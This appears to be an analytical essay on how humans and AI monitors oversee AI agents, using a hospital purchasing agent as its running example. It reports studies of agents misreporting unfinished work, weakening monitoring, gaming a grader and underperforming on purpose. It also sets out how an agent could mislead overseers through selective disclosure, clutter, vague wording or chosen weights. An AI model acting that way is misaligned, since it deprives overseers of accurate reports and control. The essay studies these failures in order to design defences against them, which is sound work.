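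*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* reports a closely related user study of a risk dashboard for AI companies. Nearly all participants said they understood what a displayed score represented, but they were less confident about how the weights affected the rankings. Participants rated their own understanding, and such ratings can differ from what people actually understand.

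### Faults behind a pass mark

Many people who use coding agents already rely on a very short report of whether the code passed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how well people oversee an agent on that basis. Thirty-six people each did six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a fault that made the tests fail, and in the rest it had a silent fault, which the tests didn't catch. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

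People readily noticed the visible faults but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

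| What happened with the silent fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the pass mark alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks | 23 |
| The person tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The person saw evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
| The person recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed it | 28 |

So in 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced any evidence that could have exposed the fault. A dashboard with a green mark for each test would have had the same gap as a single pass mark. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest adding a line that names the requirements no test had covered. This might have helped, but they didn't try it. The purchasing agent could use such a line in its report to state that the worker safety rating is based on the supplier's own answers and that no inspector has visited the factory.

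People improved after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out, fixing 28% of the silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. But this vigilance may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, so it is at most weak evidence that a head of procurement who has just dealt with a warning may go back to skimming after one good contract.

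Extra displays can also divide overseers' attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web agents that encounter manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or pre-ticked boxes. Human supervision improved avoidance of these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. However, supervisors focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as they did so.

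It is less clear whether a confidence figure would help overseers decide where to look. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that participants sensibly relied on an AI system more when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions didn't become more accurate overall. That system made one prediction at a time. An agent's confidence in a long job would itself be a single score, which could combine high confidence about the price with low confidence about the factory.

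### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An older case gives more reason to think people can question a score. From 2016, call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a tool to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It used county records to score each report from 1 to 20. Because of a technical fault, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and sometimes showed workers the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with corrected ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that workers overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

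The obvious explanation is that the workers had information besides the score. They could look up the family's records themselves, and they had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool didn't use. This information could have helped in two ways. A worker might have noticed that the score didn't fit the records. Or she might have formed her own opinion of the case without examining the score, and since her opinion followed the real risk, it would have clashed more often with wrong scores than with right ones. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) later interviewed and observed the workers and found that they knew rather little about how the tool reached its scores, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

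Every worker had this access, so measuring how much it mattered would have required a comparison with workers who saw only the score. Access also isn't enough by itself, since the programmers who worked with the coding agent could read every line of the code and still missed most of the silent faults. The call workers had two advantages over the programmers, because they did this work for a living and had a source of information other than the tool. A head of procurement who gets both her score and her dashboard from the purchasing agent has no such source, unless the hospital lets her see inspection files or speak to the suppliers.

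### More than anyone can read

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents make good oversight harder and gradually wear down the people who provide it. They say that to follow an agent properly, an overseer would have to track its reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other programs. This material is long and technical, appears faster than anyone can read it, and may change or disappear. The overseer must also judge each step as an expert would and foresee where it might lead.

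People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. After many requests for approval, people become the "rubber stamp" that Shavit and colleagues worried about. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work, because the agent now does it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

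*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other studies and reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence is only distantly related to overseeing agents, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The evidence that people take shortcuts and approve actions when tired is stronger than the evidence that their skills suffer lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The programmers' improvement between rounds suggests that some adaptation is possible when people find out quickly what they missed, but few overseers do. A head of procurement, for example, might not learn for years that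 she approved the wrong factory.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies, including one that would give her faster feedback. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. For instance, it could add an invented plan with a worker safety rating of 1 to the month's contracts, and stop it before anything was signed. They also suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and that people rotate between tasks. They warn that measuring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance and subject to Goodhart's law.

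*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It compares a guard program that sends a person five of an agent's actions to check each day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second produces more oversight but a worse outcome. At two minutes each, five hundred checks would take almost 17 hours. Choosing the right five is also difficult. When reviewers labelled 125 actions as risky or not, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A single risk score for each action would hide that disagreement. The paper's fatigue effects come from a model, not from observations of tired people.

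Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, draws a similar conclusion for people who supervise hundreds of agents. Their main task is to decide which agents to check. They need rules for when an agent must stop and ask, and summaries of goals, recent actions and pending decisions that they can take in quickly. Foster reports no experiment on what those summaries should contain.

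### Reports arranged by type of action

People often summarise how closely an agent needs watching with a single level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale from a system that may carry out a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, object that the same agent can do both trivial and consequential things. They propose that its documentation distinguish reading, local edits that are easy to reverse, messages to outsiders, payments, actions taken in somebody's name, and changes that are hard to reverse. For each type of action, the documentation would state what permission the agent needs, what signals risk, where somebody can stop the agent and how to repair a mistake.

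*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) shows why the actions an agent can take can matter more than its autonomy. It sorts actions into twelve classes and points out that, judged by its actions alone, an agent that works autonomously but can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click. An autonomy scale would rank the read-only agent as riskier.

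For the purchasing agent, a report on this plan might look as follows.

| What the agent did or proposes | Can the hospital undo it? | What the overseer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Compared 40 suppliers' prices | nothing to undo | a count |
| Drafted a contract | yes | a count, and the draft if she wants it |
| Wants to tell a supplier the hospital's price limit | no | the message, before it goes out |
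| Wants to pay a deposit | for a few days | the amount and the refund deadline |
| Wants to sign a two-year contract | only for a fee | savings, reliability and worker safety, before signing |

This arrangement saves her attention for the last three rows, but it doesn't replace a score or a dashboard. She still has to judge the contract, and the separate ratings or their average would appear in the final row. Some dimensions of impact are also harder to reverse than others. The hospital can pay to get out of the contract, but that won't undo an injury in the supplier's factory.

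*Can You Undo It?* (2026) turns the idea into software that sorts actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for those hardest to undo. The version it evaluates asks the user about actions in R2 and above and leaves existing permissions in force for the rest. A tool goes in R4 if nobody has classified it and there is no trusted description of what it does. An organisation can move some actions to a lower class if the system saves the previous state first and confirms that it did so. Saving the state can't rule out that an outsider noticed the action before it was undone, so this would suit an edited stock record better than a leaked price limit.

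Shi and DiFranzo support their proposal with an audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what an agent did, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before the action that mattered, and only 2 clearly explained how to recover afterwards. One person did the main coding, and the sample isn't representative. The audit doesn't show which controls developers have or whether people use them well, because it covers only published material.

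The closest test with people, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), gives a reason for caution. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an AI model review each action. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting something and opening private data.

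The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for people who judged every action and 54% for the AI reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then tended to say yes, and approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them.

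The three designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what made people more lenient. Perhaps thinking in categories led them to ask whether a payment was acceptable in general, when they should have asked whether anyone had requested it. If so, a report arranged by type of action should also show the instruction behind each action. But Yan tested permissions, not reports, and participants saw no weights or impact ratings.

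### A fact only the agent has

Sorting actions by type works when somebody knows beforehand which types are dangerous. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses a case in which only the agent has the information that reveals the danger. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will probably fall, but the operator can't see this from the floor. Only the operator knows how much she cares about accidents compared with speed.

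On her values, the grab is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49

and would let the robot go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Asking her costs 100 in lost time. If she would treat the question as routine and say yes anyway, the robot gains nothing by asking, and it topples the stack.

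The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. Her estimate then jumps from 30% to 100% and she stops the grab. The robot is only 50% sure that she has these values, and if she doesn't, she lets it proceed and the question was wasted. Even so, the agreement improves the expected result by

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

compared with never asking. The request is informative only because it is rare. A robot that asked before every grab would leave the operator with her original 30%.

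Scores and dashboards both miss unexpected hazards if their contents are fixed in advance. A dashboard of speed, dropped items and blocked aisles would look fine until the stack fell. The purchasing agent might read in a supplier's file that the factory locks its fire exits at night, but the supplier's worker safety rating would stay at 8 because it is based on past injuries. The report needs a place for unexpected facts, and the overseer needs to know that the agent uses it sparingly. Tong's result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the agent shares the overseer's goals and knows about the hazard. A real agent might not recognise that a locked exit matters.

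### AI models as monitors

If people can't read everything, an AI model could read it for them and pass on what matters. It can't simply wait for the agent to admit a problem, since 64 of 71 failed runs in *CURA* (2026) ended with the agent claiming that it had finished. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find the decisions that a user would want to verify. They built three sets of 100 software cases:

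- In the first, they deleted conditions from a task's written requirements, 484 in all, and left the finished code alone. The monitor had to find the choices in the code that the remaining text didn't settle, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- In the second, they kept the requirements and changed the code in five places per case. Every existing test still passed, but the program no longer did what the document described. One change counted answers as correct if they were similar in meaning, when the document required an exact match.
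- The third used real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to point to the decision that caused it, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

Human reviewers checked the reference answers. Eight models then served as monitors, first with the raw code or log and then with a version that grouped the evidence by what the agent was doing and linked each item to its source. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the first two columns show averages across the eight models.

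| What the monitor had to find | Raw records | Organised records | Best model, organised records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices the requirements left open | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Code that departs from the requirements | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| The decision a user later objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Organising the evidence helped most of the monitors, though even the best missed a lot. They also did worse on longer cases. On the real sessions, three models using raw logs found at least one piece of the right evidence in 67% of the shortest cases and 42% of the longest. This study comes closest to comparing report formats for overseeing agents, but its readers were AI models, and both formats presented evidence without scoring impact. Other AI models graded the answers in the table. The real sessions include only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, so they leave out harmful choices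 that nobody spotted.

Finding a questionable decision is one task, and knowing when to stop it is another. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested the second with AI supervisors watching AI workers in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it with a different action, but it could intervene only once per run. Canale and Soulis then restored the shop to that moment and let the worker finish the job five times after the new action and five times after its original one. The supervisor's credit was

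share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action

which removes cases where the worker would have recovered anyway. The credit can be negative. In a related test, where models examined failed runs afterwards, one model's changed refund led to no successes in five attempts, while the original action led to three, giving −60 points.

Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

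| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain on failing runs, in points | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors nearly always intervened when a run was going wrong, but they often chose the wrong moment or the wrong remedy. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points higher when it examined the same failed runs afterwards than when it watched them live. While watching live, it tended to step in early and tell the worker to read another document, and the worker could still go on to make its original mistake. So the first irreversible action isn't necessarily the one a supervisor should stop.

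Canale and Soulis subtracted 5 points for each interruption. Before that penalty, interrupting gained about 45 points on a failing run and almost none on a good one, so a supervisor should interrupt only when the chance of failure is above roughly 11%. The threshold would be higher if each interruption took up a person's time, and lower if a mistake could injure somebody.

The share of failing runs was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 purchases go wrong, and a supervisor catches all 10 but also interrupts 12% of the good ones, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. It would raise about 129 alarms, 119 of them false. Another model could easily handle those, but if they all went to the head of procurement, she would soon have good reason to expect the next one to be false.

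## Whether an agent's own figures can be trusted

Blackwell's theorem favours the dashboard for an ideal reader, but it takes both reports as given. In practice, the purchasing agent or the company that sells it may decide which measures to collect and how to combine them. If training rewarded the agent each time an overseer signed, it may have learned to write reports that get signatures. The company also wants the hospital to be pleased. A dashboard and a single score give their author different ways to mislead the head of procurement, some of which don't require false figures.

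### When a blank means bad news

According to one well-known argument, an overseer may not need to worry much about omissions. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who earns more the more a customer buys. He can withhold facts about the product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the customer can test it or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that the salesman reveals everything that matters to the customer's decision, because she assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out.

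Suppose the agent knows a supplier's worker safety rating, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and can either report it or leave the row blank. If the head of procurement took a blank for an average 3, the agent would report every 4 and 5 and could hide the rest. Once she realised this, she would take a blank to mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the agent would do better to report a 3. A blank would then mean 1 or 2, so the agent would report a 2 as well. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends when only a 1 stays hidden and she reads every blank as a 1.

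Unravelling works only if she knows that the agent had a figure to report. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that it stops early if she doesn't. Suppose the agent finds no inspection records for half of all suppliers, and she can't tell a failed search from a hidden result. If the agent also hides every 1 and 2, the average rating behind a blank is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 2.6

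So the agent gains by hiding a 2 but not a 3, and the bad suppliers stay hidden among those with missing records.

Readers must also be suspicious enough of what is left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number and either shows it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high guess. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were right on average. Senders disclosed more when players learned the result of each round, and they disclosed almost every number when players also swapped roles.

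The head of procurement rarely gets such feedback, since she finds out what a blank was hiding only if somebody investigates.

### One secret or two

A dashboard might make omissions easier to notice, because a blank row sits beside filled ones. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested something close to this with 120 students. Half played the game with one secret number from 1 to 5. The other half played with two, and the sender could show both, one or neither. Nobody learned the results until the end. The table gives the share of numbers that senders showed.

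| Secret number | Game with one number | Game with two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |

With two numbers, senders showed 1s and 2s about twice as often, because they wrongly expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing number. In both games, receivers who saw nothing guessed close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers, but the disclosure rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.8 in the first game and 1.9 in the second. A sender who hid a 1 earned about 57 points if the receiver guessed 3, but would have lost 29 if the receiver had guessed 1.

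This result is only mildly encouraging for dashboards. The students disclosed more because they overestimated their readers, and they never learned of their mistake. An agent that learns from thousands of real approvals would see how readers actually respond, and could learn that leaving a row blank hardly lowers its chance of approval.

### True but selected

An agent can also mislead by choosing among many true facts. In a second version of his model, Milgrom lets the customer take in only some of the facts the salesman has, and in equilibrium he shows her the most favourable ones. Suppose nine equally informative checks of a factory each give a result between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and the dashboard has room for three. On average, the best three results will be 9, 8 and 7. A reader who averages what she sees gets 8. A more careful reader knows that the other six results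 are below 7, so they should average about 3.5, and she calculates

(9 + 8 + 7 + 6 × 3.5) / 9 = 5

which is exactly right for a typical factory. But she can make this correction only if she knows that there were nine checks. If there had been just three, 8 would have been correct.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders chose what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. The results broadly matched the theory and suggested that the main concern is selection rather than concealment. A dashboard with every field filled in can therefore still badly mislead an overseer, who would be wise to ask how many measures the agent looked at before choosing which to show.

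### An honest test designed to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines someone who can choose which test to run but can't hide or distort the results. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she would acquit everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100.

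The prosecutor can do better with a less reliable investigation. He designs one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge, so she convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly, but the evidence doesn't make her right more often. She would have been right 70 times in 100 by acquitting everybody, and she is still right 70 times, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals.

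In the hospital's case, the safe factories correspond to guilty defendants and a safety certificate to incriminating evidence. If 30 of 100 factories are safe and several companies issue certificates, an agent that wants signatures will rely on the company that certifies all 30 safe factories and 30 unsafe ones. The head of procurement can defend herself by committing to a stricter standard than she otherwise would. If she signs only when at least 90% of certified factories are safe, the most lenient certificate she will accept can pass only 3 unsafe factories along with the 30 safe ones. This takes some discipline, because she must refuse to sign even when 60% of certified factories are safe and signing looks better than getting nothing.

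Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that anything a persuader can achieve with a detailed report can be achieved with a bare recommendation, so a persuader needs only a single grade, not a dashboard. They also show that when a persuader's best report leads the reader to take the action the persuader least wants, the reader can be certain that the action is right. In the example, every defendant the judge acquits is innocent. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust an agent's warning against a plan than its praise for one.

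### What each form makes easy

An agent that writes its own single score can choose the weights after it has seen the ratings. It can put plan A first by giving worker safety a weight below about 36%, which few people would find outrageous. The score of 6.3 then hides plan A's rating of 1. Readers of the score can't see that anything is missing, whereas the receivers in Farina and Leccese's experiment saw the words "No message" on the screen.

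If the agent designs a dashboard instead, it can't merge the 1 into another figure, but it can surround it with less important ones. It might list unit price, shipping, storage and payment terms separately, add several rows on delivery, and put worker safety eleventh. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether this kind of clutter misleads readers. Senders had to report truthfully but could make their reports as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The receivers may have overlooked the motive for the complexity or overestimated their ability to deal with it.

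The agent could also replace the figure with a phrase such as "meets or exceeds local requirements". Milgrom's ideal customer would conclude that the factory barely meets the requirements. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that senders profit from vague statements that fool less sophisticated readers. When the experimenters required precision, messages became easier to interpret, but fewer kinds of sender disclosed. A hospital that bans vague wording should therefore also forbid the agent to leave figures blank.

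When an agent has a stake in how its report looks, a dashboard is safer than a single score only if someone else chooses the rows. An agent that chooses them itself can leave out worker safety as easily as it could give it a tiny weight in a score.

### How often agents misreport

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

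These numbers are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents that METR had an AI agent search, and 21 of those were in reports by Anthropic. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Nobody counted the jobs in which agents behaved well, so a rate can't be calculated, and a company that publishes more about its failures contributes more cases.

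METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue, since none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. But the catalogue covers only incidents METR knows of, and an agent that had erased the evidence would have been far less likely to appear in it. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or kept quiet about much worse incidents.

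*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts from coding agents, some from a public collection and some from the researchers' own organisation. It found severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done or concealing an error, in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, an agent that writes a thousand reports a year would seriously oversell its work in about 18 of them. In 1.9% of the public sessions, an agent had seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. The rates for purchasing could be higher or lower than for coding, and a transcript can't expose a false statement if the evidence against it is elsewhere, such as in a factory.

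An overseer who reads "task completed" also needs to know how often agents report this when they have failed. That share was very high in the CURA experiments, and it can be very high even if agents rarely oversell their work overall. These false reports aren't necessarily lies, since an agent can be wrong about its own work.

### Training a model to confess

Training may make an agent's reports about itself more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that asks a model, after it has answered, to write a "confession". The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one and why, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A second model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward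 it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it misbehaved in half. Almost all the misses occurred because the model misunderstood the instructions or didn't detect its own mistake.

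In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader accepted them. The grader became worse at detecting such answers during training. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the model's failures, even though the same grader judged them.

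*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model might cheat on a task and then admit it because training favours whatever earns reward most easily. If an honest attempt at a difficult programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, training favours the trick. When the model has to confess, a lie might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But the truth is easy to tell, because the model only has to point out the trick, and a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

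The same reasoning favours separate lines in an agent's report. An overseer can check a specific claim such as "the worker safety rating rests on the supplier's own answers", but to check "this plan deserves a 6.3" she would have to examine everything behind the score. The confessions that OpenAI describes are in effect small dashboards, because they give a verdict and a reason for each instruction but no total.

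A commenter in an online discussion, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that the argument holds for today's models but doubts that it will last. If a model confesses to nothing, or to something trivial, the grader has to check the whole answer to know whether that is true. A model that could predict which lies would succeed might then lie. This seems right, so the results so far give more evidence about admissions than about denials.

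Barak and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also compared the model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure. The result was reversed in one test, where the model had a reason to give wrong answers on purpose because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. It often admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had been trying to avoid a high score, which may matter more to an overseer.

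Barak and colleagues also gave monitoring programs the confession, the model's written reasoning, or both. In many cases a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although confessions sometimes helped. They point out that some of these tests were poorly suited to confessions because they measured what had influenced the model, not whether it did wrong. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still not mention things nobody thought to ask about. For example, the purchasing agent might confess to inventing a rating but not mention that a factory locks its fire exits at night.

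The reliability of confessions also depends on how people use them. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that, like other monitoring tools, they could stop working if developers used them to train away bad behaviour, because that would favour models that hide it as well as models that don't misbehave. An overseer could cause this by accident if she rejected each plan that came with an embarrassing confession and her approvals served as the agent's reward, because confessing would then reduce its reward. She should act on what the agent admits but keep those decisions out of its training.

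### Rewarding honest probabilities

Much of an agent's report consists of forecasts, such as the chance that a supplier will deliver late. A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and the rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating what she really believes. The most familiar is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event it is

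(q − o)²

where q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

Suppose the agent believes there is a 30% chance of late delivery. Its expected scores for three possible reports are:

| Stated chance of late delivery | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

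Misstating a probability by d adds d² to the expected score, so the honest figure is always best. This result depends on squaring the distance between q and o. If the hospital scored the plain distance instead, the agent would do best to report 0%, with an expected score of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for the honest 30%.

A hospital can score an agent's forecasts on each dimension separately. The agent might give one probability that savings will reach $900,000, another that 95% of deliveries will arrive on time, and a third that a worker will suffer a serious injury within a year. If it exaggerates about injuries, only its injury score gets worse, so the hospital can see where its forecasts go wrong. If the agent forecast only that plan A "will turn out well", the hospital couldn't see this, and it would have to decide what counts as turning out well before it could score the forecast at all.

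The rule offers no protection if the agent gains more from an approval than it loses by misreporting. Stating a 10% risk when it believes the risk is 30% lowers its score by 0.04 on average. If the lower figure gets the contract signed and a signature is worth 0.05 on the same scale, the agent gains by understating the risk.

The scoring rule also needs somebody to observe what happened, which is easy for deliveries but not for injuries in a distant factory. Suppose the true chance of a serious injury is 60%, but the hospital hears of only a quarter of such injuries and records the rest as "no injury". The chance of a recorded injury is then 15%. An agent that says 60% gets a worse expected score (0.33) than one that says 15% (about 0.13), so the hospital would train the agent to predict what the hospital will find out rather than what will happen to the workers.

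Farina and Leccese used a related rule to find out what their students believed. More accurate beliefs earn a better chance of a fixed prize, so the rule works whether people dislike risk or enjoy it. They told the students that it was in their interest to answer truthfully, but didn't explain the mechanism beforehand because the calculations might have distracted them. An AI agent doesn't need the explanation either if training applies the rule often enough. But this also means the agent will learn from the rule as the hospital actually applies it, including any failure to record injuries.

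### Figures and formats the agent can't choose

The simplest protection is to take figures from sources the agent can't influence. The hospital can calculate savings from its own invoices and reliability from records of when goods reach its warehouse, much as payroll data replaced American nursing homes' own staffing figures. Worker safety is harder to check, because the hospital has to pay an inspector or persuade the supplier to admit one. Plan A also gives the agent the most reason to inflate the safety figure, so inspections are a better use of the money than a second check on prices.

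The overseer should also fix the rows and the weights before the agent sees any plans. The agent then can't choose the ones that favor a particular plan, and any omission shows up as a blank. She could count every blank as the lowest rating, which would give the agent a reason to search harder for records. That would be unfair to some suppliers, since many rows will be blank only because the agent found no record. It would also give the agent more reason to invent figures, because it would lose more by leaving a row empty. Milgrom's argument assumes that false figures are impossible, so an overseer who wants to penalize blanks has to check the figures she does get.

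She doesn't need to check them all. No trial of random audits seems to exist for AI agents' reports, but the arithmetic is fairly simple. Suppose an inspector looks at every tenth contract, chosen at random, and checks one of its three ratings, also chosen at random. Each rating then has a 1 in 30 chance of an audit. If the agent inflates worker safety on all of 100 contracts, the chance that the inspector catches it at least once is

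1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

If an agent inflates a figure on a single contract, random audits have about a 3% chance of catching it, so the penalty would have to be more than 30 times the agent's gain to deter the inflation. Random audits are good at exposing agents that inflate figures habitually, but they are poor at preventing a single disaster, so overseers should fully inspect the largest contracts every time.

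The agent must not be able to predict which rating the inspector will choose. Bevan and Hood wanted unpredictable measurement of English hospitals for the same reason. The inspector can still check some ratings more often than others. Since invoices and warehouse records already cover savings and reliability, most of the audits can go to worker safety. These checks work only if the agent reports separate ratings.

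Audits would also fix the scoring rule. If the hospital scores injury forecasts only on contracts that it picked at random and investigated thoroughly, it no longer records undiscovered injuries as safe years. The agent doesn't know which contracts those will be, so its best forecast on every contract is again the honest 60%. Audits would help the head of procurement too, by showing her what her agent is usually hiding when it leaves an entry blank. This kind of feedback led players in Jin, Luca and Martin's game to disclose more.

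## Turning several measures into a training reward

Even if the hospital fixes the rows of its dashboard and audits the figures, it still has to decide how the head of procurement's decisions affect the agent's training. Standard reinforcement learning needs a single number, so if she studies savings, reliability and worker safety and then gives a plan 7 out of 10, only the 7 is used in training. She combined the three measures in her head without writing down how she weighted them.

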